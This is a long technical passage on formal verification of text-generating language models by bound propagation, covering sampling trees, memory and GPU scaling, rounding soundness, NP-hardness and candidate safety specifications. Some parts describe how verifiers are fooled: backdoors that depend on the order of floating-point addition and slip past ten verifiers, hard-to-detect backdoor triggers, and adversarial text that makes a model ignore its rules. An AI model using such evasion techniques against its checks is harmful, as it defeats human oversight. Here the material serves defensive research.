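A verifier could instead merge the two candidates by letting the new embedding lie anywhere on the line between their embeddings, as in the earlier specification with weighted averages of synonyms. This adds one varying coordinate per undecided position and keeps the calculation to a single pass. However, most points on that line belong to no token, and the merged position is a large perturbation that makes later choices harder to decide. Merging is also awkward when one candidate ends the answer and the other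 continues it.

### Sampling

Many systems draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of picking the most likely one. Every token then has a positive probability, so in principle the tree always has V branches at each step. The verifier can still prove something about a single draw if the program fixes the random numbers in advance. Sampling is then equivalent to adding a fixed random offset to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The margin checks work as before on the shifted logits, but the proof holds only for those offsets.

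A specification for sampled text would normally limit the probability of an undesirable answer. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of its token probabilities, so the verifier multiplies their bounds. For example, a path of three tokens with probabilities in [0.6, 0.9], [0.5, 0.8] and [0.7, 0.95] has a probability between 0.21 and 0.68. If many answers satisfy a property, the verifier would have to add up the bounds for many such paths.

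Programs often restrict sampling to the k most likely tokens, which makes the tree smaller. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, found that models typically choose from a limited number of tokens, although not always the same ones. Their checker therefore considers only the top k at each step, with a further limit on cumulative probability. Even so, ten steps with k = 20 give about 10¹³ paths. Their method starts from a single string. *BEAVER* (2025) does too, and bounds the probability of a property by exploring a model's likely answers to one prompt. Across a set of inputs, the top k tokens can change, so a verifier can leave out a token only if it has shown that at least k others are more likely on every input.

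### Scoring a fixed continuation

Branching disappears if the specification names the answer in advance. The program can append this answer to the prompt and compute its probability without generating anything. For an answer y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x,

log P(y | x) = −(log S₁ + log S₂ + … + log S_T),

where Sₜ is the sum from the previous sections at the position that predicts yₜ. All the tokens after the prompt are constants, so bound propagation applies to this expression as it does to a classifier's output.

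Loss fusion extends to the whole answer. Any tangent to the logarithm lies above it, so log S ≤ log s + S/s − 1 for every positive s. Replacing each exponential with its chord and each logarithm with a tangent gives one linear expression in the logits of all T positions. A single backward row, which takes 42 MB, can then bound the probability of a 500-token answer from below. It also keeps cancellations between positions, which bounding each position separately would lose.

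Small errors add up over a long answer. If the bounds on each token's log-probability are off by 0.01, the total over 500 tokens is off by 5, and the probability by a factor of about 150. With an error of 0.1 per token, the factor is over 10²¹. Lower bounds on long answers are therefore likely to be too weak to use. Upper bounds can still be useful, because the probability of an answer can't exceed that of any one of its tokens. To prove that a forbidden sentence is very unlikely, it is enough to prove that one of its tokens is very unlikely at its position, although this doesn't rule out paraphrases.

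Scoring also lets us compare a few fixed answers. If a multiple-choice question has four single-token options, three margins determine which option scores highest, and the rest of the vocabulary is irrelevant. The language model is then in effect a four-class classifier, although its depth and input length cause as much difficulty as before.

### Published work on decoders

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no bound propagation through a complete decoder that generates text. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* uses ARC-Tran to verify a decoder-only transformer, but the model classifies sentences.

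Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, study edits that disable part of a network to remove a skill. They prove that the skill is gone and another skill remains for all inputs in a region around the embeddings. They used bound propagation to do this for a transformer with softmax attention and standard layer normalisation, and could vary about nine times as many input dimensions as an exact solver could handle. They describe the networks as small and the demonstration as a proof of concept.

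*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) comes closest to covering a real generator. It covers every attention head of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and a width of 768. The perturbation applies to the normalised vectors that a head reads. The bounded quantity can be the head's direct contribution to the margin between two tokens, which is the part that comes from what the head itself adds to the final vector. The paper compares CROWN and α-CROWN with a relaxation that takes more computation and links where a head attends to what it reads there. The new bounds were tighter on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty, so linear bounds can be much looser than necessary even within a single head.

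The paper also shows that, if the query is fixed, the exact worst case for one head can be computed in polynomial time over boxes and ellipsoids. If the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with two tokens. For a list of token substitutions, the worst case for one head can again be computed exactly, whether or not the query varies. These results don't extend to a proof about the next token, because a head's direct contribution leaves out its effect on later layers, and the calculation treats the scale of the final normalisation as fixed.

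## Would more hardware and better software be enough?

The time and memory requirements worked out so far are very large, but a big company could meet some of them. Thorough backward bounds for one input region of the large example model would take the processor used in the earlier estimates 145 days, but the rows are independent, so 10,000 such processors could finish in about 21 minutes. The 281 TB matrix for a text in which every token varies would fit in the combined memory of about 5,900 GPUs with 48 GB each. Published work is far from this scale. The first experiments on dividing a bound propagator's matrices between GPUs date from June 2026 and used two GPUs.

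### Dividing the matrices between two GPUs

In these experiments, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods that developers use to train large models. They built on auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, which won the verifier competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

The first method, tensor parallelism, divides both the weight matrices and the coefficient matrices among GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own part, and the GPUs then add up their partial results. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, this nearly halved peak memory per GPU, from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

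In deeper networks the saving reduces precision. The verifier needs intermediate bounds for the ReLUs inside a divided group of layers. Computing them properly would require the GPUs to communicate at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead. On image classifiers with two layers, the results matched those from one GPU up to rounding. With four layers, the bounds moved by up to 5.6, and with six layers the lower bound moved by as much as 792. The bounds remained sound, but a lower bound that is 792 too low is useless unless the margin is in the hundreds. More communication between the GPUs could in principle recover most of the lost precision, but the researchers thought it wasn't worth the engineering effort.

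The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the weights. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix. The GPUs assemble a full matrix just before a layer needs it and delete the assembled copy afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit.

| Network | Task | Peak memory, one GPU | Peak memory per GPU, weights divided between two |
|---|---|---|---|
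| 4 layers of width 4,096 | linear bounds | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 4 layers of width 8,192 | linear bounds | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 8 layers of width 4,096 | linear bounds | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| Small digit classifier of width 256 | branch-and-bound | 1.537 GB | 1.541 GB |
| Large ResNet for CIFAR-100 images | linear bounds with optimised slopes | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB |

On the wide networks, the second method saved 34 to 39% of peak memory. Each additional GPU would save less than the one before, because every GPU still holds complete coefficient matrices. The large example model has 33 GB of weights and 137 GB of coefficients for one perturbed token, so even eliminating the memory used for weights would save only 19%. With all tokens perturbed, it would save about 0.01%.

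### Slopes take more memory than weights

The last two rows of the table show no saving at all, because in those runs the weights were a tiny part of the memory. α-CROWN tunes the slope of the lower line for each ReLU. It keeps separate slopes for each output it bounds and, under branch-and-bound, for each subproblem in a batch. The digit classifier has about 1.5 MB of weights, while the slopes for a batch of 4,096 subproblems took about 1.5 GB. The ResNet has 95 MB of weights and needed over 4 GB of slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that dividing the slopes between GPUs is the critical next step. (An early version of their experiment seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for dividing the weights, but this was only because the two setups were processing different numbers of subproblems.)

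Storing one 4-byte slope for each of the large example model's 906 million feed-forward units would take 3.6 GB. A batch of 4,096 subproblems would need 15 TB. If the verifier also tuned a parameter for every product of a query entry and a key entry, a single subproblem would need another 2.5 TB before masking.

A verifier can save memory by storing slopes only for unstable neurons, since the others need no tuning. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ implementation of α-CROWN that does this. The saving depends on most neurons being stable, and loose intermediate bounds make more neurons unstable. Luna can't yet process a transformer because it doesn't support softmax or the product of two activations.

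Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran one transformer, the two-layer image classifier with about 75,000 parameters from the 2023 competition. They first had to correct three operations in auto_LiRPA because the library had fixed its array shapes for a single subproblem. The run covered 78 subproblems and used 1.02 GB on each GPU, about 3,400 times the size of the model's weights.

### Faster GPU code

Better code can also reduce running time. A verifier has to treat positive and negative weights differently when it bounds a sum, and ordinary deep-learning software has no single operation for this. Earlier verifiers therefore split each weight matrix into a positive and a negative part, each about half zeros, and multiplied by them separately. *Faith* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses GPU programs that load the data once and compute both bounds together. It also combines steps so that their intermediate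 results no longer have to be written to main memory.

The resulting verifier was 2.6 times faster on average than the PyTorch version of Shi and colleagues' method and produced the same bounds. On SST sentences, the time for a six-layer model of width 128 fell from 37 to 15.4 seconds. Bounding a ReLU became 141 times faster, and bounding the dot products in attention 26.5 times faster. But these two steps and tanh had taken only about 70% of the original running time, so removing all three would make the whole run just 3.3 times faster if the rest stayed the same.

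The benefit may be smaller for a large model. For matrix multiplication, the speedup was 5.5 times for sentences of up to 32 words but only about 3.9 times for 64 and 128 words, because the longer sentences already kept the GPU busy. The speedup also shrank as the models got wider.

A factor of 2.6 would reduce the 145 days to 56. Alternatively, the same computing budget could cover a text 1.6 times as long if the work grows with the square of the length, or 1.4 times as long if it grows with the cube. Going from the small example model to the large one makes the coefficient matrix for one free token 16,384 times as large, which is 14 doublings. With all tokens free, the increase is 20 doublings. Halving the memory per GPU removes one doubling.

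These factors can be combined with each other and with more processors, so the evidence here does not rule out computing bounds for one region of a large model. However, each region covers only one text and its perturbations.

### The ideal network and the deployed one

More hardware and faster code don't solve the problem of rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result of the network's formulas, and practically sound if the bounds contain every result the deployed program can produce.

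One reason is that the order of additions affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and the sum is rounded to 2⁵³. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together.

If interval arithmetic rounds its endpoints outward, the resulting interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the sum the program computes if the program adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and number format. But Szász and colleagues prove that if the program can add in any order, computing the interval in some orders will miss results the program can produce.

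To show that this matters, they built backdoors into a small digit classifier. One neuron added up constants whose sum depends on the numerical precision or the order of addition, and its result switched the network between normal and wrong answers. With one backdoor, the classifier, running in PyTorch on a GPU, was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

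The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN and the zonotope verifier of Singh and colleagues, which widens its bounds to allow for different orders of addition. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on order. The order-dependent one didn't activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but some possible orders of addition would activate it.

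These networks were designed to deceive a verifier, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an ordinary network. But language models run under conditions that make the problem worse. Services group requests from different users, so the number of texts processed together keeps changing. Many models also use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, in which 256 + 1 is 256. The numbers it can represent between 16 and 32 are an eighth apart, so the program would store logits of 20.00 and 20.05 as the same number. A proof that the second logit is always larger would be correct for the formulas, but it wouldn't show which token the program picks.

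Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. A cruder solution is to allow for the worst rounding error in any order. By textbook error analysis, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. Their hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. The exact sum is 512, and some orders give 0. The formula allows an error of 1,026, so a verifier that used it would have included the result that triggers the backdoor.

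For a sum of 4,096 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the allowance for rounding error is 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. If the program adds them in bfloat16, the allowance is 16 times that sum, which makes the bound useless. GPUs usually add up products in 32-bit arithmetic and round to bfloat16 when they store the result, so the actual allowance is between these two. A verifier would have to widen its ranges at every such step in all 36 layers, and nobody knows how much this would loosen the final bounds.

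One alternative is to fix the order of operations in the deployed program and have the verifier follow it. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound. Current tools do neither by default. LeCates and Wu say that Luna, like other leading verifiers, computes its bounds in floating point, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding.

### Would unlimited memory give useful bounds?

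Even with unlimited memory and computing time, and no problems from rounding, the bounds could still be too loose to prove anything, and the results of Shi and colleagues suggest that they would be.

The tested models fit on one GPU, so they didn't need the drastic steps a large model would require to reduce memory use, such as merging generators. The main step taken to reduce memory use, computing forward bounds through attention, reduced the radius by at most 0.2%, so more memory would have changed the results very little.

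The table shows the average proven radius as a percentage of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. The Euclidean (ℓ₂) results are the ones discussed earlier. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any entry.

| Layers | Yelp, ℓ₁ | Yelp, ℓ₂ | Yelp, ℓ∞ | SST, ℓ₁ | SST, ℓ₂ | SST, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 48% | 27% | 30% | 69% | 32% |
| 2 | 3% | 14% | 8% | 24% | 50% | 23% |
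| 3 | 2% | 7% | 3% | 13% | 29% | 13% |

The percentage falls with depth on both datasets and in all three norms. It doesn't measure looseness alone, since a point between the words could also change the label. Shi and colleagues note that in earlier work on feed-forward networks, the corresponding distances were around ten times larger than the proved radii. The three-layer Yelp model's factor of about 15 in the ℓ₂ norm is therefore not unusually large, but the large example model has 12 times as many layers.

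Intervals did far worse. For the three-layer Yelp model, the radius that could be proved with them was 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in all three norms. The radius is the same because intervals record only the range of each entry, and a ball of radius ε in any of the three norms allows each entry to change by up to ε.

This radius is so small that the proof covers almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the closest numbers to an entry larger than about 0.008 are more than 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ away, so the proved range contains no other number that the program could store for that entry. For an embedding with entries of this size, an ordinary run on the original sentence would establish just as much. The small radius is also a reason to avoid tensor parallelism as Vorobyov and Ilyushin implemented it, because their implementation falls back on intervals inside the network.

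### Why branch-and-bound can't simply buy the precision back

Branch-and-bound can in theory make up for loose bounds. The difficulty is the number of cases, and here the theory gives a precise warning.

Deciding whether any input in a set defined by linear inequalities makes a ReLU network's output violate a linear property is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the paper that introduced Reluplex proved this by translating a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. Finding the exact minimum margin is at least as hard, so it is NP-hard.

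A simple network shows how such a translation can work. In 3-SAT, each clause names three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. Represent each of n variables by an input x in [0, 1], where 1 means true, and represent "false" by 1 − x. For each of m clauses, add up its three values to get s and compute

1 − ReLU(1 − s).

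This is at most 1, and when every input is 0 or 1, it equals 1 exactly if the clause is satisfied. For each input, also compute

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x),

which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. Let the output be the sum of all these terms. It can reach m + n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. Proving that the output always stays below m + n/2 therefore amounts to proving that the clauses have no solution. This network has a single hidden layer with m + 2n ReLUs.

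Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. More processors divide the running time by a constant, which doesn't change this growth. But the result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may not be hard to verify, and verifiers do solve many practical problems. Fast bounds may also happen to be tight enough. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say that networks with smooth nonlinear functions are at least as hard as ReLU networks, but they acknowledge that the work they cite on this concerns training, not verification.

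The number of cases grows quickly even for small ReLU networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's verifier processed 49,888 subproblems in ten rounds on the digit classifier of width 256. A complete binary tree with that many leaves fixes the signs of only 15 or 16 neurons along each path.

Splitting ranges also helps less in transformers than in ReLU networks. Once the verifier fixes the sign of a ReLU's input, the ReLU is linear and its error disappears, but a product of two variables stays nonlinear after the range of one factor is split. The largest possible error is the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving one range only halves it. The large example model has billions of such products in each layer.

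The verifier can instead split the input region. Halving the range of every coordinate tightens all later bounds, but it produces 2ᵏ cases for k coordinates. One free embedding gives 2²⁵⁶ cases, or about 10⁷⁷, in the small example model and about 10¹²³³ in the large one. Splitting exhaustively is therefore infeasible, though a good verifier would split only where the bounds are too loose and might need far fewer cases.

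Splitting the input works best when there are few coordinates, as in aircraft control networks with five inputs. A text specification could be similarly small. The earlier example, which allows weighted averages of a token and its seven synonyms, has seven free coordinates, and halving the range of each gives 128 cases. With forward bounds, these would take about 900 times as much computation as an ordinary run, or 25 seconds on the same processor. More hardware would make the bounds meaningfully more precise here. But if the proof only has to cover the eight actual tokens, eight ordinary runs are enough.

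### What tighter relaxations gain

Better lines and planes would also improve precision, but for products a better fixed rule would gain little. The planes that Shi and colleagues use already have the smallest average gap of any planes that bound a product, if each point in the rectangle of possible values counts equally. If both factors range over [−1, 1], this gap is 1. Huang and colleagues found a curved bound with an average gap of ⅔, but bound propagation needs a plane, and the plane that touches their bound at the centre has an average gap of 1 again.

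Every blend of the two standard planes has the same average gap. Tuning the blend for each product can still help, because a proof depends on the gap at the input where the margin is smallest. The table shows the average ℓ₂ radii with the fixed planes and with tuned blends.

| Layers | Yelp, fixed | Yelp, tuned | Gain | SST, fixed | SST, tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3232 | 5.4% | 0.4657 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
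| 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2213 | 4.9% | 0.3291 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1415 | 8.8% | 0.2706 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

With three layers, testing one radius took up to 100 seconds instead of up to 21. Huang and colleagues also tried tuning where a plane touches their curved bound, but this gave smaller radii than the blends did, and on one-layer SST models it did worse than the fixed planes.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the blend on models with up to six layers. A quick rule picks one of the two planes for each product by comparing the areas of the resulting errors. It took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the fixed planes and gave radii up to 1.8 times larger at six layers, although in a few cases the radii were smaller. Full tuning, which produced the 3.6-fold gain mentioned earlier, took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. Both gains are the largest for individual sentences, and most sentences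 gained less.

Full tuning is slow because each step recomputes the bounds for the whole network. In one example, tuning started from random blends, proved the property after about 100 steps and passed the fixed planes' margin only after about 600. In another, the fixed planes failed and tuning succeeded after about 800 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the fixed planes, which could save many of these steps.

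If the large example model needed a similar number of steps, tuning would increase the time per region on 10,000 processors from 21 minutes to between 12 and 34 hours. This would be expensive but possible. It matters more whether the gain in precision from tuning would keep up with the loss.

If the radius halves with each layer, as in the pessimistic extrapolation above, a 3.6-fold gain from tuning makes up for less than two layers. But the gain grows with depth, and if it multiplied by 3.6 every six layers, it would reach about 2,200-fold at 36 layers. The earlier extrapolations put the loss between the third and last layers at anywhere from 640-fold to 8.6 billion-fold. Tuning could therefore cancel the loss at the low end of this range but would make little difference at the high end. The typical gain at 36 layers would probably be much smaller than 2,200-fold, because the factor of 3.6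 is the best single case.

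## What could be specified for a model that generates text?

Even perfectly tight bounds could prove a property only if someone had first stated it precisely. Stating a property is easy for a classifier, because the output is one of a few labels. Requirements for text generators are usually sentences like "the assistant never reveals the password". A verifier can't use such a sentence until someone decides which inputs it covers, what counts as a violation and how often a violation may occur.

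### Inputs, property and quantifier

The input set could be a single prompt, small variations of a prompt or every prompt a user might type. Bound propagation needs a set that it can enclose in embedding space, such as a ball, a box or the weighted averages of a few embeddings. It can also handle a list of texts by enclosing them together or one group at a time. "Every attempt to trick the assistant" doesn't work as an input set, because nobody can list its members or define a region that encloses them.

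The property can be a formula in the logits or a program that reads a finished answer and returns yes or no. Linear formulas suit bound propagation best, since each inequality needs only one backward row. A program is more flexible, but the verifier has to follow every branch that generation could take. The program's author also has to decide what counts as a violation. A search for the password "tulip42" would miss it spelt backwards or with spaces between the letters.

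The quantifier sets how many cases the property must hold for. If a system samples from the full softmax, every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every string, including the password. No model can then meet a requirement that it never output the password, however well its developers trained it. The specification has to limit the probability instead, to one in a billion for example, or the program that picks tokens has to rule some of them out. For prompts too, the property may have to hold for all of them or only for a share, such as 99.9% of those drawn from some distribution. Bound propagation deals with claims about all prompts, and a claim about a share of them needs statistics as well.

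### Six candidates

The table lists six specifications, starting with the easiest to state. Here s is a text and x is its embeddings. The logit of token v is z_v(x), its probability is p_v(x), and G(s) is the answer the model gives to s when it always picks the most probable token.

| Specification | Formal statement | Linear in the logits? |
|---|---|---|
| The next token t is the same throughout a small ball | z_t(x) − z_v(x) > 0 for every v ≠ t and every x within ε of x₀ | Yes |
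| A forbidden token f stays unlikely | p_f(x) < δ for every x in X | No, but a linear condition is sufficient |
| Listed substitutions don't change the answer | G(s) = G(s₀) for every s in a list S | Yes, once the answer is fixed |
| The answer obeys a grammar L | G(s) is in L for every s in S | No, but linear conditions at each step are sufficient |
| Violations are rare | the probabilities of all violating answers to s add up to at most δ | No |
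| No prompt of up to n tokens yields harmful text | G(s) is harmless for every s of up to n tokens | No, and "harmless" has no formula |

### A ball that contains one sentence

The ball is the specification closest to what published verifiers prove for classifiers. In the large example model, computing forward bounds for one free token would take at most about two minutes on the processor used in the earlier estimates. But the proof may not cover any text other than the original.

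Suppose embeddings have only two entries and the prompt is "The film was good". The embedding of "good" is (1, 0.2), that of "great" is (1.1, 0.6), and all other words are further from "good". The model chooses between a full stop and an exclamation mark, and its margin for the full stop is 1 − 2x₂, where x₂ is the second entry of the last word's embedding. For "good", the margin is 0.6. In a ball of radius 0.29 around "good", x₂ is at most 0.49, so the margin is at least 0.02 and the model chooses the full stop at every point in the ball.

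This proof is correct and covers infinitely many inputs. But "great" is 0.41 away from "good", so the ball contains the embedding of only one word, and the proof covers only one real sentence. Running the model once on that sentence would have established the same result. With "great" in place of "good", the margin is −0.2 and the model prints an exclamation mark.

In a real embedding table, other tokens are even less likely to fall inside the ball. If all entries were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the specification let each entry change by up to 1, two entries would differ by no more than 1 about 52% of the time. For a second token to lie in the ball, this would have to be true of all 4,096 entries, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Real embeddings are not independent, and "good" and "Good" may be quite close together, so a developer should compute the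 distance from one token to all the others before attempting a proof. This takes a few billion operations.

The points between token embeddings do matter in some systems. A model that accepts pictures may receive vectors directly from an image encoder, and these vectors needn't match any row of the embedding table.

### Forbidden tokens

One backward row can be enough to prove that a forbidden token stays unlikely. The forbidden token's probability stays below δ if one other token's logit always exceeds its logit by more than ln(1/δ − 1).

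The result covers one token at one position. The same word may have other tokens, for example with a capital letter or a leading space, and the model can also write it as several shorter tokens. Suppose the developer wants at most a 0.1% chance that the token appears anywhere in a 500-token answer. The probabilities at the 500 positions could add up, so each has to stay below 0.0002%, which requires a lead of 13.1. This lead must also hold after every partial answer the model could have written by then, so the input set grows from a few versions of a prompt to all their possible continuations.

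### Substitutions from a list

Lists of synonyms describe changes that users actually make, and for long lists bound propagation has an advantage over trying every case. Suppose ten words in a text of 2,048 tokens each have seven synonyms, and every word and synonym is a single token. There are then 8¹⁰ possible texts, or about 1.07 billion. Running the large example model on all of them would take 3 × 10²² operations, or nearly a year on the same processor, though reusing computation across texts that begin the same way would shorten this. A region that contains all the weighted averages of the synonyms has 70 free coordinates, and computing forward bounds for it takes about as much computation as 70 ordinary runs, or two seconds.

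Tightness is again the obstacle. Most points in the region are mixtures that no user can type, and one of them may cause the verifier to fail even if the model gives the same answer to all 1.07 billion texts.

Spelling mistakes are harder to handle because a tokenizer may encode "receive" as one token but split "recieve" into several. The extra tokens shift the positions of the tokens after them, so the specification has to allow for changes in length.

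A proof over a list of synonyms also depends on whether the synonyms preserve the meaning of the text. "Ill" is often a synonym of "sick", but in a review that calls a guitar solo sick, the word is praise, and replacing it with "ill" should change the answer. A proof that the answer stays the same also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine for the original wording, the proof guarantees that it will recommend the same wrong dose for every other wording the list allows.

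### Grammars and rules

A grammar determines which tokens may come next at each point in the answer. When the model always picks the top token, the verifier has to show at each step that no excluded token can rank first. It can do this by showing that one permitted token always scores higher than every excluded token, as described earlier.

Undecided choices are less of a problem here than in a proof that the answer stays the same. Take the pattern of four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits, with one token per digit. If the bounds leave all ten digits possible at each of the eight places, following each choice separately produces up to 10⁸ branches. But the pattern accepts any digit, so the verifier can let each digit's embedding be any weighted average of the ten digit embeddings and check the whole pattern in one pass. This adds nine coordinates per digit, or 72 in total.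 As before, the merged region may be too wide for tight bounds.

With sampling, the property is false unless the program blocks the excluded tokens. The pattern also allows invalid dates, such as 2026-02-31.

Some specifications go further than syntax and can still be checked by program. Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses logic to define when a language model follows the rules in its prompt. Suppose the prompt gives the facts A and D and these rules:

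- A implies B.
- A implies C.
- D implies E.
- C and E together imply F.

A model that follows the rules derives B, C and E, and then F. Xue requires it to keep the facts it has, apply every rule whose conditions hold, and derive nothing else. The model can violate each requirement separately. If it ignores "D implies E", it misses E and then F.

Xue found such failures in real models. In one example, near-gibberish at the end of the prompt made a model ignore the rule "If I have Wool, then I can create String". The model left out String and the Fishing Rod, which depends on String. Definitions like this work for rules with explicit conditions and conclusions, so an instruction like "Be considerate" would first need to be translated into that form.

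### Rare violations

When a model samples its answer to a single prompt, the natural specification limits the total probability of all violating answers. *BEAVER* defines a prompt as safe if the model's answer passes a given check with a probability of at least a threshold τ, and risky otherwise. The check can be any deterministic program that reads the finished answer, such as a text search, a code analyser or a trained classifier.

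Bound propagation adds little when the specification covers one exact prompt. The prompt is a single input, so there is no set of inputs to bound, and running the model normally gives the next-token probabilities without any relaxation. The difficulty is the number of possible answers, and tools that already work on real models handle this without bound propagation. Activation bounds would become useful if the specification covered a whole set of similar prompts, but verification would then involve the branching described earlier.

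The proof also covers only the part of the tree that the method explores. Gross and colleagues write their properties in a temporal logic, which lets a user ask for the probability that a text eventually becomes biased or always stays below some limit. But their method follows only the most likely tokens. If these make up at least 90% of the probability at each step, the texts covered after ten steps may account for as little as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability. Even if none of those texts violates the property, up to 65% of the probability remains unchecked.

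A distribution over prompts adds a second probability, since the specification can allow a small share of prompts to be risky. The guarantee becomes less reliable the more users' prompts differ from that distribution, and attackers search for the prompts that a typical sample misses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for mathematical safety guarantees, gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

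BEAVER acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so its guarantees are relative to the chosen check. If that check is a toxicity classifier that misses sarcastic insults, the certified probability does not count them as harmful.

### Every prompt up to a given length

The most ambitious specification covers all prompts of up to n tokens. The large example model has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so there are 6.4 × 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. Bound propagation could enclose them all by letting every position range over a box around the entire embedding table. But different prompts should get different answers, so even the exact range of most margins over this box would include both positive and negative values. The verifier would have to split the box into a vast number of smaller regions.

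The property may also be undesirable as stated, because a model that repeats text on request violates it when given harmful text to repeat.

Checking each prompt separately is no way out. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, state that any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens this is about Vⁿ, so it grows exponentially with the length. They don't spell out the proof where they state the result, but the standard argument is short:

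1. Suppose a verifier declares a model safe after trying all prompts except one.
2. Take a second model that gives the same answers to every prompt the verifier tried and a harmful answer to the remaining one.
3. The verifier sees the same answers from both models, so it declares the second model safe as well.
4. That is false, so the verifier is not sound.

Choosing prompts at random doesn't help much. A verifier that tries half of them misses a single bad prompt half the time.

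The argument assumes that the verifier sees only inputs and outputs, that it must be right about every prompt, and that nothing is known in advance about how answers to different prompts are related. The last assumption is still reasonable for a network with 8.2 billion parameters, even though such a network can't represent every conceivable function, because the second model needs only one exception. A ten-token trigger takes about 172 bits to write down, so a network of the same size can easily contain one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention research on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

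The query bound assumes a black box, so it doesn't apply to bound propagation, which reads the weights and covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation. The NP-hardness described earlier does apply to it and, like the query bound, concerns the worst case. Tolerating a small share of bad prompts also helps, because random testing can then give a statistical guarantee with a manageable number of queries.

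Agarwal and colleagues recommend restricting the prompts to a set with a compact description, such as a regular language, and replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a weight on each transition. Existing algorithms can then analyse the automaton. However, their construction starts from a single attention layer and builds a matrix with one row and one column for every string up to a chosen length. With this vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, the matrix would have 5 × 10²⁰ entries. Unless a small part of the matrix can be selected, the exponential computation moves from analysing the model to converting it into an automaton.

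They also explain why a global Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the embeddings, is not enough. The bound measures distances between embeddings, while the specification concerns strings, and it gets looser with every layer. If each of 36 layers could double a difference, the bound would allow that difference to grow by a factor of about 69 billion. Many tasks also require attention to concentrate sharply on one position, which training a model to have a small bound prevents.

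### Can anyone define harm?

The dispute over formal safety guarantees is mostly about the word "harmful" in that last specification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a specification should often describe outcomes in the world, since a restriction on outputs may not capture what people care about. For example, a specification might require that an answer contain no dose above the limit, but proving that nobody who follows the answer takes too much requires a mathematical model of how people respond. Their framework therefore combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a guarantee relative to both.

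They acknowledge that this is hard for a chatbot. Whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. One could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the network's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Measurable substitutes for harm are subject to Goodhart's law, which means that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. For instance, if the rule forbids 200 names of dangerous chemicals, a model trained to be helpful within the rule may learn to describe the chemicals without naming them.

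The proposed remedies are to choose narrower properties or to make the uncertainty explicit. An engineer may be able to define a collision for a whole car without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it can't make certain listed pathogens. Where people are too unpredictable for a precise model, the world model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier must check all of them. The guarantee can also account for the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

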